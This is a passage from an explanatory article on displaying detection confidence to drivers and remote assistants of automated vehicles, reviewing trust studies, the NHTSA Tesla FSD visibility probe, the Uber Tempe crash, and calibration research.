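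A driver who takes longer to decide after seeing a low confidence value may be using the extra time well, by looking at the pedestrian, or poorly, by puzzling over the number. Decision times alone cannot show which. The delay matters either way, because a car at 30 km/h travels more than 8 metres per second.

Takeover times have a similar weakness, since they don't show whether the driver should have taken over. Suppose a car meets ten difficult situations and can handle seven of them. A driver who takes over quickly every time scores very well on takeover time but makes the right decision only three times. Never taking over would be right seven times, but the car may crash in the other three.

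In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts studied the takeover decisions of 20 people in a simulated semi-autonomous car. Participants made more correct decisions when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability. The sample is small, but correct decisions measure how well people use a confidence display more directly than takeover time does.

In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (2016), Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues put 34 volunteers in a motion simulator and gave them notices that the system was performing below its best but still working. The danger was the car drifting out of its lane, and some drivers took over before any drift began. Fewer drivers responded late when every notice matched a real need to take over, but drivers judged the notices useful and acceptable even when some were unnecessary.

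Experimenters presumably scripted the confidence in all these simulator studies, as they did for the heartbeat. A simulated car has no real camera, so it mistakes a poster for a pedestrian only if somebody programs the mistake. The experiments therefore show what people can do with scripted confidence, but not what they would do with a real detector's raw scores, which are often too high.

### Trust ratings point in every direction

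Better takeovers did not consistently go with higher or lower ratings of trust:

| Study | Confidence in | Behaviour | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | whole system | faster takeovers | lower |
| Beller and colleagues | whole system | longer time to collision | higher |
| Kunze and colleagues, heartbeat | whole system | longer time to collision | fell as fog thickened |
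| Peintner and colleagues | one prediction | slower decisions | lower |
| *Communication of Uncertainty Information* | whole system | less use of the other task | higher with sound and vibration |

The bars in Helldin's study and the face in Beller's both helped drivers when the automation reached its limits, but the bars lowered trust and the face raised it. Whether either change is an improvement depends on whether drivers trusted the car too much or too little to begin with. Peintner and colleagues' participants rated the display with confidence values as less usable than the one without, which is a clearer drawback.

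The goal is appropriate trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. An average trust rating cannot measure this. Suppose one driver trusts a car 70% in all weather, while another trusts it 95% in sunshine and 45% in fog. Both average 70% over a drive that is half sunny and half foggy, but only the second driver adjusts their trust to the conditions.

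Kunze and colleagues asked for trust ratings repeatedly during the drive, so they could see that trust varied with visibility only in the group with the heartbeat. The other group trusted the car about as much in thick fog as in clear air. The ratings were also somewhat related to behaviour. A trust rating 10 points lower went with about 0.6 fewer search tasks solved per minute. But the simulated car failed only once, at a moment the experimenters had chosen, so it had no true reliability to compare with a rating of, say, 45%.

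Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that a reliable system promotes trust but may also make people worse at monitoring it. A driver who has seen a car handle 1,000 junctions has good reason to look away at the next one, but will then be slow to notice if the car fails.

Better-adjusted trust doesn't always make driving safer. In experiments for a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen used augmented-reality cues to show drivers what the car could sense. The drivers adjusted their trust better and liked the displays, but the displays had no major safety benefits.

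### Real networks, shown on video

In a 2022 study at Ulm University, Colley and colleagues showed people what real networks detect and predict, including their mistakes. They filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm with a phone and ran two networks on the video. One coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signs yellow. The other predicted whether each person intended to cross the street. A circle above the person's head showed the prediction and was yellow if the intention was unclear. No suitable network existed to predict vehicles' paths from video alone, so the researchers added the paths by hand, along with a colour scale for how certain each one was.

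Colley and colleagues showed 216 people the same drive online and asked them to imagine sitting in an automated car. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of overlays, or none. Participants rated the overlays of predictions worse than those of detected objects or the car's planned path. People who disliked an overlay also thought less of the car's abilities. The researchers concluded that participants in general trusted the car too much.

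Only some of these overlays showed a confidence score. The researchers argue that colouring the detected objects conveys uncertainty because undetected objects stay uncoloured. But a solid red figure, like the pictures on production cars' screens, does not show how certain the network was. Viewers can spot a missed pedestrian only by comparing the overlay with the street and looking for people without colour. In an earlier Ulm study, people felt they understood the situation better with overlays of this kind, but their trust did not increase.

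In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) studied displays of the paths that a car predicts for other vehicles and plans for itself. They first asked 280 people online to compare ways of showing uncertain paths in a simulated scene, including colour, transparency and different shapes. Colour worked best, in line with the sorting experiment on road overlays. Another 238 people then watched video of a real drive, with paths from a real prediction and planning system. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer.

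People who saw the paths also rated the car's steering and speed control higher, although the drive had already happened, so the overlays could not have improved it. The paths may have helped them understand how the car plans, or may just have made the car look competent, and a trust rating does not distinguish between the two.

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (2025), Jansen, Colley and colleagues tested whether people's views change with practice. Fifty participants watched videos of real drives every morning and evening for three days, as if commuting. As in the 2022 study, networks coloured the road users and predicted whether pedestrians would cross. The networks sometimes labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian, drew an outline badly or predicted the wrong intention.

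Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, and evening ratings were higher than morning ones. But the overlays may not be the cause, because this compares earlier sessions with later ones, and people may grow more comfortable with any automated car after six uneventful rides on a screen. Nothing suggests that the networks improved over that time, so the rise in trust was not a response to a more reliable system. Participants had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions, and they asked to see the car's intended path and to have a way to intervene.

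All the Ulm participants watched as passengers. They could not brake and did not have to decide whether a doubtful red figure was a person, so the studies cannot show whether the overlays would help people supervise better.

### Coloured boxes for remote assistants

Remote assistants' whole job is to supervise, so overlays might be expected to help them most. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*. In an online study, 114 people played the role of a remote assistant and watched seven computer-generated scenes in which an automated vehicle came to a safe stop, for example at a construction site or in front of a crowd of pedestrians. One group saw plain video, and the others saw vehicles and pedestrians marked with boxes, a solid colour fill, or both.

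The solid colours that Brandt and colleagues call saliency maps conveyed no confidence values, and the detections were scripted and perfect.

| | Understanding and predictability (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 3.13 | 3.23 |
| Boxes | 3.18 | 3.14 |
| Solid colours | 3.17 | 3.20 |
| Both | 3.08 | 3.16 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was any difference in how well people felt they understood the situation in any of the seven scenes. Ratings of complacency, the attitude that the system needs little watching, differed slightly across the four groups overall (p = 0.042), but no two groups differed significantly from each other.

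The study was large enough to rule out a big effect. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true difference in understanding between boxes and plain video is probably between −0.2 and +0.3 points on the five-point scale. But some of the paper's figures cannot be right. The group sizes add up to 109 instead of 114, and ages between 18 and 47 with an average of 41.5 cannot have a standard deviation of 14.9.

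The overlays may also have failed to help because a box around a pedestrian who is already in plain view adds little to the video and does not explain why the vehicle stopped. An overlay would give an assistant more information if it showed that the vehicle had missed someone or had low confidence in what it had detected, but neither happened in these scenes. The participants, recruited through a panel of local residents, LinkedIn and acquaintances, only filled in questionnaires and never had to decide whether a stopped vehicle could safely drive on.

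## How can a displayed confidence mislead the person reading it?

In the simulator experiments, a script matched the displayed confidence to the car's actual ability. A real score may be too high, and even an accurate one misleads a person who misunderstands what it measures. "Pedestrian, 0.94" describes one box on the screen, but a driver may read it as a sign that the car has found everybody on the street, or that it will brake.

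### The pedestrians without a box

Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians. Its detector draws boxes around 850 of them and around 50 other things, so 850 of its 900 boxes are correct, a precision of 94%. If the scores match the precision at every score level, they average 0.94 and the detector is perfectly calibrated, even though it missed 150 pedestrians. A driver who takes the 94% as the share of pedestrians the detector finds will expect only 60 misses.

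The two shares can be much further apart. Taylor and colleagues cite a test in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one set of driving images and ran it on another. At its operating threshold, only 13% of its detections were false, but it missed 58% of the objects, even under a lenient matching rule (an IoU of 0.1). Someone who checked only the boxes on the screen would have thought the detector was fairly good.

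Drivers can't easily correct this impression by checking the blank parts of the screen. Suppose the 1,000 pedestrians were spread over 20,000 places where a person could stand, such as gaps between parked cars. The display left 19,100 of those places blank, and 150 of the blank ones (0.8%) held a person. A driver who checks the blank places finds nobody more than 99 times in 100 and will probably stop looking, even though those places hold 15% of all the pedestrians.

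A miss "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it, so a car cannot count its own misses while it drives. It may be able to recognise conditions in which misses become common, such as glare or fog, and warn the driver about them.

### A warning that came too late

Tesla has tried to warn drivers when its cameras can no longer see well. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver stays responsible. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla added a "degradation detection system" for this purpose when it began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021.

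The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doubts that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects impaired visibility and alerts drivers well enough. It opened an investigation after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility. The first stage ran from 17 October 2024 to 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). According to the closing summary, in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

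NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. The analysis covers nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, and Just Auto reports that the regulator was examining six more. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a finding that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in each of the further crashes that came to light in Tesla's answers.

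If the screen drew only what FSD had detected, those drivers would have seen an open lane, with no warning that something might be in it. This is an inference, because NHTSA's summaries describe late alerts and undetected vehicles but give no confidence scores. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page and found that nearly all were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction, so the public can't tell whether the detector's scores fell as the view got worse.

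Tesla updated the warning system after the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

The latest official step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July requesting more information. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report by the website Electrek. According to the same item, the questions cover a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

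Making the warning more sensitive also produces more false warnings. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in 5 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A system that catches 90% of those minutes, but also gives a warning in 2% of the clear ones, produces 4.5 correct warnings and about 20 false ones. Fewer than one warning in five is correct, and drivers may start to ignore them. It is also hard to tell from a camera's own images how impaired its view is, as Taylor and colleagues found with fog. The heartbeat display in Kunze's simulator avoided this problem only because a script supplied the visibility.

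### An hour of driving is 108,000 images

A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. A detector that falsely reports a pedestrian in one image out of 10,000 therefore makes this mistake in about 11 images an hour, even though that error rate makes it seem close to perfect.

What the driver notices depends on how the errors are spread over time. If they are independent, a false pedestrian appears for a thirtieth of a second every five or six minutes, and the tracker filters out nearly all of them. If they come from posters, each poster may fool the detector for three seconds, or 90 images in a row. At the same error rate, a false pedestrian then appears only about once every eight hours, but it lasts long enough for the car to brake.

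A miss rate is ambiguous in the same way. A detector that finds pedestrians in 95% of the images they appear in may miss each pedestrian in about one image in 20, which hardly matters, or it may detect 19 out of 20 pedestrians in every image they appear in and never detect the other one.

A detection rate per pedestrian is more useful than one per image. Suppose a car has a 99.5% chance of detecting each pedestrian in time, and it passes 200 of them on a trip across town. If the misses are independent, the car detects everybody on only 37% of trips (0.995²⁰⁰). Real misses cluster at night and in fog, so more than 37% of trips would have no misses and a few would have several. Either way, the car misses an average of one person per trip, which few drivers would guess from "99.5%".

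One remedy is to define each level of the display by how often the driver can expect some event, such as having to take over. A hobby designer working on openpilot's screen, typedbyhumans, proposes three colours. Cyan means the driver should need to take over less than once in ten minutes, yellow means every few minutes or more often, and red means probably within seconds. Engineers can check this scale against driving logs, and drivers can understand it without knowing what a detection is. Drivers can also see from the definition that even cyan allows up to five takeovers an hour.

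The design has separate bars for steering, accelerating and braking. The designer dropped an earlier version that changed the colour of the screen's border, because a driver who saw yellow couldn't tell what openpilot was unsure about. The border was also yellow most of the time, so people would have got used to ignoring it.

The evidence for the bars comes from the designer's own drives. The steering bar turned red on a sharp exit before openpilot's alert came. The accelerator bar never turned red, and the braking bar gave no useful warning when the car kept accelerating towards traffic that might have been stopping. The software compares a takeover prediction with a fixed number, so a cyan bar means "less than once in ten minutes" only if somebody has set that number using data from real takeovers.

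### Vehicle, other, bicycle

The woman pushing a bicycle in the earlier example got a score of 0.61 for "pedestrian". Someone who reads that as a 39% chance that the road is empty is badly wrong, because most of the uncertainty was about which class of object she belonged to.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can depend on the difference. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Its timeline gives the class that the software assigned to her:

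| Seconds before impact | Class |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) |
| 4.2 | vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | bicycle |
| 1.5 | other |
| 1.2 | bicycle |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 110 metres away. At 44 mph, hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Without them, it treated her as standing still, outside the car's path.

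The timeline lists classes and predicted paths but no confidence scores. If a screen had shown "vehicle, 0.5" and then "other, 0.5", both scores could have been calibrated. An observer might have taken them as doubt about whether anything was there, or as a sign that the car was monitoring something. Either way, the observer would have missed the real problem, which was that the software had no usable forecast of her movement.

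A high score for a detected object does not guarantee that the car will respond to it. In the Uber crash, the software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming, but it did not brake immediately. Uber had built in a one-second delay so that the car would not react to false alarms, and the car began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The case is therefore not evidence that a display misled anyone.

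A display of what a car intends to do shows more directly than a confidence score whether the car will brake. Tesla began rolling out such a display in November 2026, and Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes. A network now generates a continuous, lifelike view of the drive from above the car, so the driver can see what FSD plans to do. According to the notes, this view replaces all the "explicit model signals". That may make the plan clearer but the detections harder to judge, because in a realistic picture a cyclist the system is unsure about looks as solid as one it is sure about, unless Tesla marks the difference.

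### Showing "human" instead of "cyclist"

Another remedy is to show a broader class when the detector is uncertain about a narrow one. *AR-CP* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea) does this with conformal prediction, which is related to the method for limiting misses. Conformal prediction replaces the top class with a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%.

To build the sets, a program subtracts the correct class's score from 1 for each labelled object. It then finds the value that about 90% of the results don't exceed. If that value is 0.80, the set for a new object includes every class that scores at least 0.20. For the woman with the bicycle, the set is "pedestrian" (0.61) and "cyclist" (0.22).

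The program then finds the narrowest class that covers everything in the set. In Doula and colleagues' class tree, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all belong to "human", so the windscreen display draws a human figure over her. The broad class must be right at least as often as the set contains the right class. As with limits on misses, the guarantee depends on the new objects being like the labelled ones.

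The broad class can also be too broad to be useful. The tree puts "bicycle" under "vehicle", so the only class that covers both "pedestrian" and "bicycle" is "thing". That label is always correct, but it would have given the Uber's safety driver very little information. The main result, a reduction from about six classes per object to one, also follows from the design, because one label replaces the set however large it is.

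The figures behind that result are also odd. Doula and colleagues tested the method on 22 street videos with 11 kinds of road user. Two ways of building the sets needed about six classes to include the right one 90% of the time. A third included it 94% of the time with sets averaging 1.01 classes. The top class alone must therefore nearly always have been right, which makes it hard to see why the other two needed six.

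In one user study, 15 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched real street scenes in snow, heavy rain and darkness. They had to count cars, trucks, cyclists or pedestrians.

| | No overlay | Box with list of classes | Figure of the broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting score (higher is better) | 4.25 | 8.62 | 10.26 |
| Mental load (lower is better) | 15.91 | 14.20 | 12.42 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 2.10 | 4.40 | 5.37 |

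People did best with the figure, but the box and the list alone produced nearly three quarters of the improvement in counting. Much of the benefit may come from any mark that shows where to look in a snowstorm. The study could have tested this with a box showing a single class, but it didn't include one. Participants also didn't have to drive or decide whether to brake. Some of the participant percentages can't be right, because a group of 15 people can't be 50% students and the shares for knowledge of self-driving cars add up to 105%.

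The display can also mislead by leaving an object unmarked. To avoid clutter, it marks only objects with large class sets, so a person looking at the windscreen cannot tell whether the detector has classified an unmarked pedestrian with confidence or missed them. Taylor and colleagues note that class sets of this kind do not account for missed objects at all.

### Ten right answers prove little

It is hard for a driver to learn from experience how often boxes labeled "90%" are correct. Suppose they are actually correct 80% of the time. If a driver checks ten of them, there is a 38% chance that at least nine are correct, which would make the label seem accurate. Telling 80% from 90% fairly reliably takes around 100 checked boxes, and few drivers will keep count.

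Serious failures are rarer and so harder to learn from. If one car fails at 1 junction in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the first has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 junctions without a failure, and the second has a 90% chance. A driver who has seen no failures after 1,000 junctions can't tell which car they have, although one fails ten times as often as the other.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when displayed confidence is wrong, using a task easier than driving. They asked 126 people online to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered first, then saw an AI system's answer with a confidence percentage, and could change their mind. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group,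 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points above or below these averages. The third group therefore saw confidence overstated by 10 points on average, which is realistic judging by the nuScenes detectors.

After ten practice photographs without feedback, most people in the two groups with wrong percentages thought that the confidence was about right. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the practice. The gain is how much participants' accuracy improved once they had seen the AI's advice:

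| Average displayed confidence | Recognised the error, not told | Gain, not told | Recognised the error, told | Gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | no error | 11.9 points | no error | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's displayed confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of its advice. Overconfidence led them to accept wrong answers, and underconfidence led them to reject right ones.

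Telling people about the problem did not restore the benefit. After the warning, those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Their trust in its answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the rating scale, though it was right as often as before. They seem to have responded to the warning by discounting all of the AI's answers instead of subtracting 10 points from its percentages. A label on a car's screen saying that its scores tend to be too high might have the same effect.

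The direction of these effects probably carries over to driving better than their size does. Participants had time to think, had given an answer of their own, and lost nothing by being wrong. Li and colleagues expect people to be more cautious when the stakes are high. Unlike participants shown a photograph of Chicago, a driver can check a detection box by looking through the windscreen, but may have only a second to do so.

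### When an inflated number helped

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) seem to contradict this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used data from thousands of interactions to model how people take AI advice into account, then adjusted the displayed confidence to get the best final answers. Across four tasks with hundreds of participants, showing the AI as more confident than it was improved results, even when the original scores were calibrated.

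Overstating the AI's confidence can bring people closer to the right figure when they give its advice too little weight. Suppose someone starts at 50% and moves only halfway towards the number on the screen. If the AI's correct confidence is 70%, showing that number moves the person to 60%, while showing 90% moves them to 70%. Li and colleagues raised the average displayed confidence by 10 points without modelling how people weigh advice, while Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the change to people's behaviour. Vodrahalli and colleagues' measure of success also includes how confident people were in their final answers, so part of the improvement may be in confidence rather than in correct decisions.

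This method would be risky in a car. A driver who took the displayed 90% at face value would be overconfident by 20 points, and a carmaker can't know which drivers will do that. The engineers would also be knowingly showing a false number.

Accurate confidence scores don't guarantee better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of a model. When people could see the model's confidence, they relied on it more where the score was high and less where it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. The paper suggests that to correct a model's errors, people need knowledge that the model lacks. A driver has plenty of such knowledge in clear weather, but in thick fog the driver's eyes and the car's cameras are likely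 to miss the same pedestrian, so a low score would come when the driver has little to add.

Pilots did better with a similar display. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) put 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw its confidence continually updated. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working. This result may not carry over to most drivers, who haven't been trained to cross-check instruments as instructor pilots have.

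### Five per cent steps

A percentage suggests more precision than most detectors have, so designers often recommend showing a few levels instead. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020) tried both formats in *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective…*. Their displays showed the confidence level of a car's estimate of the time left until the driver had to take over. This differs from confidence in a detection, but people have similar problems interpreting it.

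In a pilot study, five people saw four designs for displaying confidence, without any explanation. Four of the five thought a vertical bar with seven steps showed the time remaining. Participants found a percentage in steps of 5% unrealistically exact and a smiley with three expressions too coarse. In every design, they found a medium level of confidence hard to interpret. When they ranked the four designs, the bar tied with the percentage for first place, even though most of them had misread the bar.

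Hecht and colleagues then turned the bar into a symbol like a phone's signal-strength icon, dropped the colours and added a caption. In a driving simulator study with 32 people, the symbol had no significant effect on usability, frustration, trust or acceptance, and most participants preferred the display without it. Hecht and colleagues cite earlier research on displays for recommended films and news stories, which found that a few discrete levels were easiest to understand. However, a follow-up showed that the displays made people slower at finding relevant items and no more accurate. In another study they cite, some drivers never noticed when a coloured reliability bar changed.

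Levels such as "high" and "medium" also don't correct an overconfident score. In the example of the 300 detections, a rule that shows "high" for every score above 0.9 would have applied to the boxes scored 0.95, 20% of which were false. The boxes scored 0.75 might have been labeled "medium", and 60% of them were false. An engineer who set the levels by measured precision instead would label these two groups "medium" and "low", but would have to measure precision again for fog.
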